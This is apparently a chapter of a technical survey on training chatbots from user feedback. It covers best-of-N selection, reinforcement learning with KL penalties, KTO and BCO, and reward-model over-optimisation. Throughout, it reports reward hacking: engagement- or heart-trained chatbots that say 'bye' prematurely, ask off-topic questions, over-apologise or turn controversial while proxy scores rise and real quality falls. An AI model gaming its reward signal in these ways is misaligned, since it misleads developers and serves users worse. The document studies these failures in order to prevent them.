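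More candidates can even make the result worse, because a larger set is more likely to include a bad reply that the classifier mistakenly gives a high score. Schweisthal and colleagues tested this on school mathematics problems, whose answers they could check. For each of three language models, the average score of the selected answer kept rising as N increased, while accuracy peaked and then fell. A developer who looked only at the score would choose the largest N. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, prove that a modified selection method can avoid this problem when the goal is to win pairwise comparisons.

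Schweisthal and colleagues instead keep ordinary best-of-N and use real ratings to choose N. Their method needs only one rated reply per prompt, which the chatbot writes without selection. The developer generates extra replies to the same prompt and finds the share $F$ that score lower than the rated one. If replies rarely repeat, best-of-N makes the rated reply $N F^{N-1}$ times as likely, so its rating gets that weight. For N = 4, the weight is 2.9 if the rated reply outscores 90% of the others and 0.5 if it outscores 50%.

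The full method also uses a model that predicts ratings, which makes the estimates more precise. The developer then picks the N with the highest cautious estimate of improvement, or sends ordinary replies if no N shows a clear benefit. This is a sensible way to choose N, but if the ratings came from a chatbot's users, the estimates would be biased by which replies people decide to rate.

### Chai's experiments with longer conversations

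CHAI's researchers had earlier tested choosing replies by score on their app's users (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023, *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*). Their chatbot, a six-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on novels, normally produced four candidate replies, which a much smaller model scored. They inferred most of the smaller model's training labels from users' behaviour, counting a reply as good if, for example, the user kept talking afterwards or didn't press the button that requests a new reply.

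In A/B tests, conversations were up to 70% longer than with the same chatbot without selection, according to the paper's summary. The best result in its tables for four candidates is 51%, from a classifier trained on 12 million examples. Using 16 candidates instead of four added about 14%, which may account for the higher figure. These tests included new and existing users. To measure how many people came back, Irvine and colleagues followed groups of at least 10,000 new users for 30 days.

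The next table compares three classifiers with the chatbot that had no selection.

| What the classifier predicted | Conversation length | Requests for a new reply | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| User keeps talking | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| User doesn't request a new reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The classifier that lengthened conversations most was the worst of the three at bringing users back. Conversation length and retention both measure engagement, but the replies that most improve one can differ from those that most improve the other. Neither measures appropriateness, and a user may keep returning to a chatbot that is bad for them.

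The app also asked users to rate 5% of replies from one to four stars, which is closer to asking them to judge quality. Users gave four stars to 84% of the replies they rated. A classifier that predicted at least three stars lengthened conversations by 9.8%, but one that predicted four stars lengthened them by only 1.2%, which is within the margin of error. Irvine and colleagues concluded that avoiding bad replies mattered more than finding the best ones.

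The default stayed at four candidates because of cost and delay. In a test, adding one second to the chatbot's response time made conversations 3% shorter, and adding two seconds made them 6% shorter. If that trend continued, a delay of four or five seconds would cancel the benefit of using 16 candidates. People may wait more patiently for some services. In *LLM-Based Re-Ranking for Real Estate Search* (2026), a conversational property service added a step that ranked listings with a language model. The step made responses 4.2 seconds slower and raised running costs by about 7%, but users clicked on 5.3% more of the recommendations.

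### Meta's comparison of signals

Conversations could run longer because the replies are better or because they provoke people into answering. Pang, Roller and colleagues examined this in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023), using public data from Meta's BlenderBot. They trained separate classifiers to predict whether the user would reply at all, write a long reply, or reply with positive sentiment or joy. For the sentiment and joy signals, the user's reply also had to contain at least five words. They also tried predicting how many more messages the user would send, but dropped this because the classifiers were right less than 60% of the time on a balanced test.

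For each conversation, the chatbot wrote 20 candidate replies and the system picked the one with the highest score. Five crowdworkers then compared this reply with the chatbot's ordinary one and chose whichever was more sensible, engaging and friendly. The majority decided the result. Separately, GPT-3.5 labelled undesirable behaviour, and its labels matched the researchers' own more than 90% of the time.

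In this table, the lead is the percentage of comparisons the selected reply won minus the percentage it lost. The other columns give the percentage of replies that showed each behaviour.

| Signal used for selection | Lead over ordinary replies | Asks for information | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary replies) | – | 32.5 | 17.0 | 9.0 |
| User replies | −1.0 | 47.5 | 24.5 | 12.5 |
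| Reply of at least 20 words | +12.0 | 46.0 | 17.0 | 12.5 |
| Reply of at least 5 words | +5.0 | 56.0 | 19.0 | 9.5 |
| Positive or neutral sentiment | +8.5 | 60.0 | 13.0 | 6.0 |
| Positive sentiment | +6.5 | 41.0 | 9.5 | 6.0 |
| Joy | +9.5 | 49.0 | 8.5 | 6.0 |

Selecting replies that were likely to get any response raised the average predicted chance of a response from 95.7% to 99.9%, but crowdworkers liked these replies no better than ordinary ones. More of them were controversial, perhaps because controversy provokes people into answering, but with about 200 replies per signal, the increase in controversial replies could be due to chance. There is stronger evidence that selecting for joy halved the number of controversial replies.

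Only the leads of the 20-word and joy signals were significant at the 5% level. Part of those leads may come from choosing among 20 candidates by any reasonable method, since picking the reply to which the chatbot assigned the highest probability gave a lead of 3 points.

Joy is an imperfect sign of appropriateness. Someone whose father has just gone into hospital is unlikely to respond joyfully to even the kindest message, so a classifier trained on joy may give good condolences low scores. Pang and colleagues similarly warn that avoiding controversy could discourage serious discussion of injustice or misfortune.

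All the signals increased the number of requests for information, some of them off topic. A user might answer an irrelevant question out of politeness, and the classifier would then learn to favour such questions.

When Pang and colleagues excluded off-topic, controversial, unfriendly or insincere replies from their evaluation, the lead for the 20-word signal rose from 12 to 16 points and the lead for joy from 9.5 to 17. This supports filtering candidates before ranking them, as LaMDA did. However, a working system would have to send another candidate in place of each excluded reply, and that candidate might be worse than the replies the researchers counted.

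## Fine-tuning the chatbot on the classifier's score

A service that uses best-of-N selection has to generate N candidate replies to every message. Fine-tuning moves the extra computation into training. The developer adjusts the chatbot's parameters until its first reply tends to be the kind that selection would have picked, so the service needs to generate only one reply per message. But a developer can easily switch selection off, whereas fine-tuning changes how the chatbot behaves in every conversation, including kinds that the developer never tested.

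### Imitating high-scoring replies

The easiest method, called rejection sampling, is to generate many replies, keep those with the highest scores and train the chatbot to imitate them. For each conversation in a sample of Meta's traffic, Nie and colleagues picked the most suitable model from a pool, used it to generate several replies and scored them. They kept the highest-scoring reply if its score reached a threshold, and otherwise left the conversation out. Supervised training on the kept replies then made them more probable, token by token.

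The pool included models with 405 billion parameters, although Meta deployed only models with 70 billion, which are cheaper to run, so the deployed chatbot could learn from replies better than its own. The team rebuilt the collection from recent traffic for every new version, and mixed in some of the data that Meta used to fine-tune Llama 3.1 so that the chatbot would keep its general abilities.

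The threshold removes a conversation from the training data when none of its replies pass, so the conversations that the chatbot handles worst nearly disappear. The chatbot also learns to imitate whatever the kept replies happen to have in common. To catch this, Nie and colleagues compared accepted and rejected replies on features such as length, emojis and stock phrases.

Repeating the process quickly strengthens the selection. If each round trained the chatbot to imitate perfectly the best of four of its own replies, two rounds would match picking the best of 16 replies from the original chatbot, and ten rounds would match the best of about a million. With that many candidates, there are many chances for any flaw in the classifier to affect which reply is chosen.

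### Repairing the low-scoring replies

*When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade* (Shi, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) describes JUICER, a system that tries to correct bad replies instead of discarding them as rejection sampling does. The team used BlenderBot 2, an earlier Meta chatbot with three billion parameters, and conversations in which crowdworkers had judged every reply. After a bad reply, the worker explained the problem in the next message. To imitate a real service, where most replies go unrated, the team hid 80% of the judgements, leaving 7,768 labelled replies. For 1,376 of these, a worker had written a better version.

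The team used these examples to train two models. The first, a satisfaction classifier, labelled the remaining replies as good or bad. Its accuracy, averaged over good and bad replies, was about 75% with only the conversation and the reply as input, and about 95% with the user's next message as well. The second, a reply corrector, used a bad reply and the user's complaint about it to write 60 alternatives. The team kept the alternative that the classifier rated best, or skipped the example if the classifier rated all 60 as bad. The classifier was probably less accurate at this step because the alternatives had no next message from the user.

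A complaint such as "You are talking nonsense!" identifies a bad reply but doesn't help anyone correct it. The team therefore kept only the corrections that followed more usable complaints, about 62% of all corrections. They judged usability by how closely the complaint resembled the chatbot's next reply.

Finally, they trained BlenderBot 2 on the good replies and the corrections. In one version they added DIRECTOR, a method that also learns from the bad replies. It gives the chatbot a second output layer, which estimates whether each possible next token belongs in a good reply. Crowdworkers then talked to the chatbots, judged each message and rated the whole conversation out of five.

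| Further training of BlenderBot 2 | Good replies | Conversation rating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.2% | 3.09 |
| Corrections written by people | 39.4% | 2.89 |
| JUICER | 41.9% | 3.06 |
| JUICER with DIRECTOR | 45.5% | 3.34 |

JUICER raised the share of good replies by 8.7 percentage points, compared with 6.2 points from training on the human-written corrections alone. Conversation ratings improved only when the chatbot also learned from bad replies. The best result with access to every hidden judgement was 47.0%, so JUICER with DIRECTOR achieved most of the benefit with a fifth of the labels.

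This may not carry over to a public chatbot, whose users rarely explain what went wrong. Shi and colleagues tested their classifier, without retraining it, on 923 replies from the public version of BlenderBot 3. Including the user's next message raised its accuracy only from 56.6% to 59.7%, compared with 50% for guessing. A corrector that relied on the classifier's labels would often change replies that were fine.

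### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning uses the score itself, so a reply that scores 0.9 can have more influence than one that scores 0.6. It also needs an explicit limit on how far the chatbot may change. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, give the usual objective, which in the notation used here is

$$J(q) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)$$

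Here $p$ is the chatbot before fine-tuning, $q$ is the chatbot after it, and $r(x,y)$ is the score of reply $y$ in conversation $x$. The first term is the average score of the new chatbot's replies. The second is the KL penalty, which grows as the new chatbot's probabilities move away from the old chatbot's, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, training might raise the score but worsen something the classifier doesn't measure, such as grammar.

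This objective has an exact solution:

$$q^*(y\mid x) = \frac{p(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

A reply's new probability is proportional to its old probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, and $Z(x)$ is the number that makes all the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the best possible $q$, substitute $Z(x)\,q^*$ for $p\,e^{r/\beta}$ in the objective, which then becomes

$$J(q) = \beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,q^*)$$

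The first part doesn't depend on $q$. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when $q$ equals $q^*$, so that is where the objective is highest.

Suppose a user writes that their father is in hospital, and the chatbot has only two possible replies. One lists the visiting rules, and the other asks how he is doing.

| Reply | Old probability | Score | New probability, β = 0.25 | New probability, β = 1 |
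|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists the visiting rules | 0.80 | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.71 |
| Asks how he is doing | 0.20 | 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.29 |

With $\beta = 0.25$, the first reply gets $0.8 \times e^{0.8} = 1.78$ and the second gets $0.2 \times e^{2.8} = 3.29$. Dividing each by their sum, 5.07, gives probabilities of 0.35 and 0.65. With $\beta = 1$, the penalty is four times as heavy, so the chatbot still usually lists the rules.

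The penalty also keeps the chatbot from always giving the better reply. With $\beta = 0.25$, the original chatbot has an average score of 0.3 and no penalty, so its objective is 0.300. The solution in the table has an objective of 0.406. A chatbot that always asked about the father would have an average score of 0.7 but a penalty of 0.402, so its objective would be 0.298, slightly worse than with no training.

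Only differences between scores matter, because

$$\frac{q^*(y_1\mid x)}{q^*(y_2\mid x)} = \frac{p(y_1\mid x)}{p(y_2\mid x)}\;e^{(r_1-r_2)/\beta}$$

The choice of $\beta$ therefore reflects how much the developer trusts the classifier. If the classifier scores a reply 0.1 too high, the error multiplies the odds of that reply by 1.5 when $\beta$ is 0.25, and by 7.4 when $\beta$ is 0.05. Best-of-four selection can make a reply at most four times as likely, but reinforcement learning has no fixed limit.

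The developer must also decide whether the score is a probability or the number $u$ that the classifier computes before the sigmoid. Correcting P[Love] for its extra positive examples leaves differences in $u$ unchanged, but it shrinks the gap between outputs of 0.5 and 0.9 from 0.4 to about 0.066. With the corrected probabilities, the developer would need a $\beta$ about six times smaller to get the same effect on two such replies.

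### How training approaches the solution

Nobody can calculate $Z(x)$ for a real chatbot, because it is a sum over every possible reply. Training instead approaches the solution through many small updates, each based on the scores of a few replies.

For a long time the default method was proximal policy optimisation (PPO). It uses an additional model to estimate the finished reply's score from the text written so far. Training then makes tokens more likely if they lead to a better result than expected. PPO needs a lot of memory, because the computer has to hold the chatbot, its original version, the reward model and the estimating model at the same time.

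A newer method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), does not need the estimating model, and Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) note in *Humanline* that it often performs better too. The chatbot writes several replies to the same message, and each reply's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 become advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Training makes every token in the last two replies more likely and every token in the first two less likely. A rule called clipping stops rewarding changes to a token's probability once it has moved by more than a set proportion, such as 20%, in one step.

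Dividing by the standard deviation means that scores of 0.50, 0.52, 0.54 and 0.56 produce the same advantages as scores of 0.20, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.80, although the smaller differences may be only noise in the classifier. Nie and colleagues chose prompts whose scores were low or varied widely, which should reduce this problem.

Nie and colleagues also compared GRPO with a method that learns from pairs of replies, using the same starting model and training data for both. In an A/B test, GRPO scored 1.52% higher on a measure of how regularly people used the chatbots. They think this is because GRPO uses the scores of all the replies, but they regard other design choices as potentially more important than the exact formula.

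The scores in that training came from annotators' preferences. Nie and colleagues used their classifiers of user signals only to choose examples for imitation, and they kept just two of the five, which predicted the chance of a thumbs-up and the chance that the user would continue the conversation. They call it an open question how to use such signals well in reinforcement learning. Their caution seems reasonable, because a wrong score in rejection sampling adds one bad example to the collection, while in reinforcement learning it can lead the chatbot to produce more and more replies like the one that scored too high.

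### Combining appropriateness with other scores

Developers want replies to be more than appropriate, so they often combine several scores. Ziegenbein, Skitalinskaya and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Rewriting of Inappropriate Argumentation using Reinforcement Learning from Machine Feedback*, show how sensitive the result can be to the weights. Their system rewrites inappropriate arguments from online discussions, for example by removing insults and shouting. An appropriateness score alone would not require the rewrite to make the same argument, so they added a score for similarity of meaning:

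$$r(x,y) = w\,a(y) + (1-w)\,m(x,y)$$

Here $a$ is the appropriateness of the rewrite $y$, $m$ is its similarity to the original $x$, and $w$ is the weight on appropriateness. A KL penalty kept the system near its starting point, a Llama model the team had fine-tuned to follow instructions.

The appropriateness classifier was trained on 2,191 arguments, each judged by three annotators. The team used it to label a much larger collection, then trained the rewriting system on the 35,537 arguments the classifier marked as inappropriate. They tested the system on 225 other inappropriate arguments and hired people to rewrite them too. Five evaluators rated each rewrite from 1 to 5 for appropriateness and for how well it preserved the meaning. They also compared rewrites in pairs, and the team calculated rankings from these comparisons.

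| Weight on appropriateness | Classifier marked as appropriate | Appropriateness, judged by people | Meaning preserved, judged by people | Average rank out of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 62.1% | 3.22 | 4.17 | 4.32 |
| 40% | 37.3% | 2.70 | 4.75 | 5.15 |
| 50% | 82.7% | 3.15 | 3.38 | 4.01 |
| 60% | 93.3% | 3.50 | 2.96 | 2.43 |
| 100% | 96.0% | 3.77 | 2.65 | 1.89 |
| Rewritten by people | 77.3% | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3.18 |

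Raising the weight on appropriateness from 40% to 50% more than doubled the share of rewrites that the classifier marked as appropriate. A weighted sum can easily produce such a jump. Suppose a near copy has a similarity of 0.9 and an appropriateness of 0.1, while a freer version has 0.4 and 0.7. At a weight of 40%, the near copy scores higher, with 0.58 against 0.52. At 50%, the freer version scores higher, with 0.55 against 0.50. Developers should therefore test several weights rather than trust one that sounds balanced.

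The results also show that a classifier's scores can overstate progress. With equal weights, reinforcement learning raised the share of rewrites that passed the classifier from 62.1% to 82.7%, but people rated the rewrites slightly less appropriate than before, at 3.15 compared with 3.22. The classifiers used for testing were similar to the one used for training, because the team had trained all five on overlapping parts of the same data. A more independent classifier might have shown a smaller gain.

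Evaluators ranked the version trained only on appropriateness first, above the human rewrites. But it preserved the least of the original meaning, and it occasionally reversed the writer's position by changing a single word or adding counterarguments. Ziegenbein and colleagues point out that they asked readers to judge the rewrites, not the original writers. Someone who had argued angrily for a policy would probably object if the rewrite opposed it, even politely.

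### Meta's training on heart reactions

Han and colleagues ran the clearest test of this kind of training on a public chatbot. They fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with P[Love], their classifier for predicting heart reactions, combined with a helpfulness model and a safety model that were both trained on annotators' comparisons. Each model scored replies to its own set of prompts. For example, P[Love] scored replies to real users' messages, and the safety model scored replies to messages designed to provoke harmful answers.

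At each step, the chatbot wrote four replies to a prompt, and the team trained it on the best one, with a KL penalty. The method is therefore halfway between imitation and the reinforcement learning described above. A training run took one to two days on 256 Nvidia H100 processors. The team trained three versions, all with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety. The weight on P[Love] was 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

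They then randomly assigned users to the three versions, each of which answered at least a million messages. The table includes the results of this A/B test and scores on fixed sets of prompts.

| Weight on P[Love] | Change in heart reactions | Average P[Love] | Helpfulness score | Unsafe replies | Unnecessary refusals | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.0221 | 1.53 | 11.4% | 14.9% | 0.72% |
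| 0.1 | +9.7% | 0.0260 | 1.46 | 12.8% | 13.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 0.0293 | 1.28 | 12.7% | 14.6% | 2.8% |

Hearts became more common, though the 28% increase amounts to only 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. The 95% confidence intervals run from about 1% to 19% for the lower weight and from 19% to 37% for the higher one. These intervals treat every message as independent. If some users give many hearts and others never give any, the true uncertainty is larger, and the lower weight's 9.7% increase might not be statistically significant, though the higher weight's 28% increase is much more secure.

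P[Love] predicted increases of 18% and 33%. Both are within the intervals, so the classifier remained fairly accurate even for chatbots trained to score highly on it.

Han and colleagues describe the losses in helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but the differences in score are easier to interpret than the percentages, because scores from a model trained on comparisons have no natural zero. If the reported scores are raw, a gap of 0.07 implies that annotators would prefer the original chatbot's reply about 52% of the time, and a gap of 0.25 implies about 56%. The higher weight therefore caused a noticeable but modest decline. Unsafe replies also became slightly more common in both versions trained on hearts, which fits the team's observation that the safety and heart scores tended to conflict.

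The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks. Reply length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, where users had already been giving most of them.

### Why the chatbot kept saying "bye"

The version with the highest weight on P[Love] sometimes said goodbye for no reason. When a user typed gibberish several times in a row, it answered each message with another farewell. Han and colleagues did not see this repetition with the lower weight, but that version also used "bye" nearly three times as often as the original. In one example, it responded to a greeting by saying how nice it had been to chat. Both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

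This happened because users tend to give a heart as they leave a conversation, which made messages containing "bye" twice as likely as the average message to have one. The classifier learned this association correctly, but saying goodbye doesn't please a user who wasn't planning to leave. Training scored each reply separately, so the chatbot wasn't penalized when a premature goodbye ended a conversation that might have gone well.

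The goodbyes probably contributed little to the rise in hearts. If messages containing "bye" remained twice as likely to get a heart, increasing their share from 0.72% to 2.8% would have raised the total number of hearts by only about 2%. Most of the 28% increase must have come from something else, such as the warmer tone. A developer who looked only at the number of hearts could easily miss the problem, because the increase was large and mostly genuine.

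Han and colleagues suggest rewarding a high P[Love] score only when the helpfulness score is also high. With a weighted sum, a large gain on one score can make up for a loss on another. Suppose a goodbye scores 0.9 on P[Love] and 0.3 on helpfulness, and a useful answer scores 0.4 and 0.7. With equal weights, the goodbye wins by 0.60 to 0.55. Requiring a helpfulness score of at least 0.5 rules out this goodbye, though a goodbye could still win when the user really is leaving and a farewell counts as helpful. This is probably a better design, but it relies on the helpfulness model giving premature goodbyes low scores.

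### Learning straight from good and bad labels

A developer can also fine-tune on users' labels without building a separate classifier. The idea comes from rearranging the solution to the KL-penalised objective:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{q^*(y\mid x)}{p(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The change that fine-tuning makes to a reply's probability therefore acts as a score. The chatbot could serve as its own reward model if $Z(x)$ were known. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) avoids needing $Z(x)$ by training on pairs of replies to the same message, since $Z(x)$ cancels out when one reply's score is subtracted from the other's. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (2025) describes DPO as a simpler form of RLHF that eliminates the reward model. But a chatbot's users normally see one reply and either like it or don't, so their ratings don't come in pairs.

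Ethayarajh and colleagues designed KTO for single labels. The name stands for Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, after the psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. Let $\rho = \log\big(q(y\mid x)/p(y\mid x)\big)$ be the change in a reply's log-probability since training began. Training tries to raise the average of

$$v = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(\rho - z_0)\big) & \text{if the label is good}\\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0-\rho)\big) & \text{if the label is bad}\end{cases}$$

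where $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ are the weights on good and bad examples. The reference point $z_0$ estimates how far the chatbot has moved overall. KTO estimates it by pairing each conversation with a reply from a different one and averaging the changes in log-probability. If training simply made a certain style more likely everywhere, $z_0$ would rise too, and the good examples would gain little. The chatbot has to learn what distinguishes them.

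Suppose a liked reply has 100 tokens, each of which has become 10% more likely. Then $\rho$ is 9.5. With $\beta = 0.1$ and both weights equal to 1, $v$ is 0.72 if $z_0$ is 0 and 0.61 if $z_0$ is 5.

The curve flattens at both ends, so examples that strongly contradict what the chatbot has learned have little effect in KTO. When $\beta(\rho - z_0)$ is −5 for a liked reply, the example has about 1/38 of the effect it would have at 0. Binary cross-entropy gives the most weight to confident mistakes. Largely ignoring such examples helps when the user clicked the wrong button, but it can also prevent the chatbot from learning something difficult and true.

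KTO compensates for unequal numbers of good and bad examples by weighting each good example by $\lambda_D$ and each bad one by $\lambda_U$. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving the good examples 1 to 1.5 times the total weight of the bad ones. If a chatbot receives seven complaints for every compliment, each compliment should have 7 to 10.5 times the weight of a complaint. When avoiding harm matters more than producing good replies, they suggest giving the bad examples more total weight. In one experiment, they discarded 90% of the good examples, and KTO still outperformed DPO trained on all the data.

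In another experiment, they trained KTO on only one reply per prompt, which reduced the training data by 72%. A language model preferred the KTO model's replies to reference answers 63.1% of the time, and the DPO model's 60.0%. The margin of error was nearly four points for each, so KTO did at least about as well as DPO with much less data. However, the labels came from datasets of comparisons that the team split into single examples. Real users choose which messages to rate, and KTO doesn't correct for that.

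### Later methods for unpaired labels

Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, address part of this problem. Their method, BCO, treats the chatbot itself as a classifier. It takes $\beta\rho$ as the classifier's output and applies binary cross-entropy to the thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels. They prove that this loss is always larger than the DPO loss, so pushing it down also limits the DPO loss. The proof needs only the fact that

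$$(1+e^{-a})(1+e^{-b}) > 1+e^{-(a+b)}$$

for any $a$ and $b$. Subtracting a moving average from the scores brings the two losses closer together. On one dataset of comparisons, KTO achieved only about half of DPO's improvement, whereas BCO performed about as well as DPO.

BCO also corrects for the fact that likes and dislikes come from different conversations. If a chatbot writes well but programs badly, most of its likes come from writing requests and most of its dislikes from programming requests. Training could then lower the probability of nearly everything the chatbot says about programming. BCO uses a small model to estimate how likely a prompt is to come from the liked group, and gives each disliked reply the weight

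$$\frac{P(\text{liked group}\mid x)}{P(\text{disliked group}\mid x)}$$

If a disliked reply to a programming request has a 20% chance of coming from the liked group, it gets a weight of 0.25. A disliked reply to a writing request with an 80% chance of coming from that group gets a weight of 4.

This balances the topics, but it assumes that users are equally selective about what they rate within each topic. Morandi and Viswanathan's simulation showed that this assumption can be badly wrong. Jung and colleagues also used artificial likes and dislikes to test this correction, counting a reply as liked if its helpfulness score in a public dataset was 5.

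Later work has extended both methods. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) is about adapting models to individual users. According to the paper, BCO's loss preserves a useful training signal across examples, whereas the signal from KTO's loss would fade. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) applies KTO's approach to models that refine many tokens together instead of generating text from left to right.

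Training directly on labels removes the need for a classifier, but the chatbot can then learn only from labelled replies. A classifier can score new replies as the chatbot changes. In tests on following instructions, Liu and colleagues found that models trained on fresh replies beat a leading model 1.3 to 1.6 times as often as models trained on a fixed collection did. This held for DPO, KTO and GRPO, so fresh replies seem to matter more than the choice of algorithm.

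Liu and colleagues closed this gap with two changes to training on fixed data. They regularly replaced the comparison model $p$ with a recent version of the chatbot, and they ignored tokens whose probability had already moved too far. Training ran up to six times faster than with fresh replies. The method worked only when the starting model was already fairly likely to write the replies in the fixed data. Recent replies that users have rated should meet that condition, because the chatbot wrote them.

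The BlenderBot experiments support keeping the classifier. Users' thumbs ratings improved a small chatbot much more when a classifier trained on them labelled every message than when the chatbot trained on them directly. KTO and BCO, newer methods for training directly on such ratings, might reduce the difference, but neither can learn from messages that users left unrated.

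## Repeating the cycle without overfitting to the score

A classifier's scores are most reliable for replies like the ones people rated, but fine-tuning changes the replies the chatbot writes. Suppose that in the rated messages the chatbot apologised only after real mistakes, and users liked those apologies. The classifier learns to score apologies highly, and fine-tuning makes them more frequent, until the chatbot apologises even after giving someone the correct train times. No user has rated a reply like that, so the training data has no example to teach the classifier to score it low. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) reports a case like this, in which the reward model overvalued apologies, the chatbot kept producing them, and the training run collapsed.

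Over-optimisation occurs when the classifier's score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure falls. The usual remedy is to collect ratings of the new chatbot's replies, retrain the classifier and repeat the cycle.

### The over-optimisation curve

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how quality changes during optimisation. Asking people to judge enough replies would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters instead and treated its "gold" score as the truth. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of replies, trained smaller reward models on most of those labels, and then optimised a chatbot against the smaller models' scores. The gold score rose at first and then fell, even as the smaller models' scores kept rising.

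Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised chatbot and the original. The gain in the gold score closely followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

In the first formula, $\alpha$ is the gain per unit of distance at the start, and $\beta$ is how quickly that rate shrinks as the chatbot moves away from the original. They play similar roles in the second formula, which is for reinforcement learning and doesn't hold very close to $d = 0$.

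Suppose $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.25 for best-of-N selection. Choosing among six candidates gives a $d$ of about 1 and a gain of 0.75. Choosing among about 150 gives a $d$ of 2 and the maximum gain of 1. Adding more candidates then reduces the gain, and at a $d$ of 4, or about 24 million candidates, the selected replies are no better than ordinary ones. The gain always peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, so a reward model with half the $\beta$ peaks at twice the distance and twice the gain.

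Gao and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error. If the score is the true quality plus random noise, some replies score high by chance, so choosing high-scoring replies raises quality more slowly than the score but doesn't lower it. They attribute the fall in quality mainly to replies unlike the training data. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the rated examples, but not at lengths no rater saw.

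Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the problem, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were hardly better than guessing. At any given distance from the original chatbot, the gold score was the same with or without the KL penalty, so the penalty had only the effect of stopping training sooner. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings. Their experiment also leaves out raters' mistakes, because the gold score is correct by definition.

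Later work found similar curves elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to models trained directly on preferences, so removing the separate reward model doesn't remove the problem. Correcting for reply length didn't either. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), a chatbot trained on a specially trained judge's scores reached an independent rating of 803 and then fell to 501, below the 542 of a chatbot trained with an off-the-shelf judge. A developer who compared them only at that point would have wrongly picked the off-the-shelf judge, even though the specially trained one had produced the higher peak.

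A decline isn't inevitable, however. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) followed a small model through 100 training steps and 25,600 answers, and the average reward never exceeded the share of answers that were correct. The run was short, and its questions had an answer key. Without one for appropriateness, a developer would find it much harder to confirm that the scores were still accurate.

How far it is safe to go depends on how much rating data there is. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, show that with $M$ comparisons and a limit of $K$ on the KL divergence, the achievable gain grows roughly as

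$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

Once $K$ is larger than $\log M$, the ratings contain too little information to justify moving further. Because this threshold grows only with the logarithm of $M$, extra data helps surprisingly little. In the simplest version of the theory, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit on the gain by only about 41%. Experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons fitted the formula well, even when noise reversed about a third of the labels. But all the comparisons involved replies from one fixed model, so the result doesn't show how much a developer would gain by rating the new chatbot's replies instead.

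### What another round adds

Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit of repetition from their formula. Suppose the chatbot covers the same total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model each time. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same and the distances add up, the total gain is

$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\Big(\alpha - \beta\log\frac{d}{k}\Big) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k)$$

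The benefit of repetition is the last term, $\beta d \log k$. A second round adds $0.69\,\beta d$, a third $0.41\,\beta d$ and a fourth $0.29\,\beta d$. Repetition doesn't change the $\alpha$ term, so it doesn't recover what the chatbot loses to ordinary noise.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested this over four rounds, again with a large reward model in place of people. With one round, the gold score became negative once the KL divergence passed about 200, but after four rounds it stayed positive even at high divergences. The improvement flattened after about three rounds, roughly in line with the formula, and some over-optimisation remained.

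Training each reward model on all the ratings collected so far worked much better than using only the newest ones, and restarting each round from the original chatbot was much safer than continuing from the latest one. A chatbot trained the second way over-optimised again in the second round and never recovered, even though each round brought a new reward model. The models were tiny by current standards and the KL penalty was very weak, so a careful developer might see less damage.

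Meta's developers had already learned some of this while training an earlier family of chatbots. *Llama 2* (2023), the paper on that family, describes collecting annotators' comparisons every week because a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" on a new version's replies. The third version learned only from selected replies by the second and became worse at writing rhyming poems. The developers fixed such losses by adding the best replies from all earlier versions to the training data.

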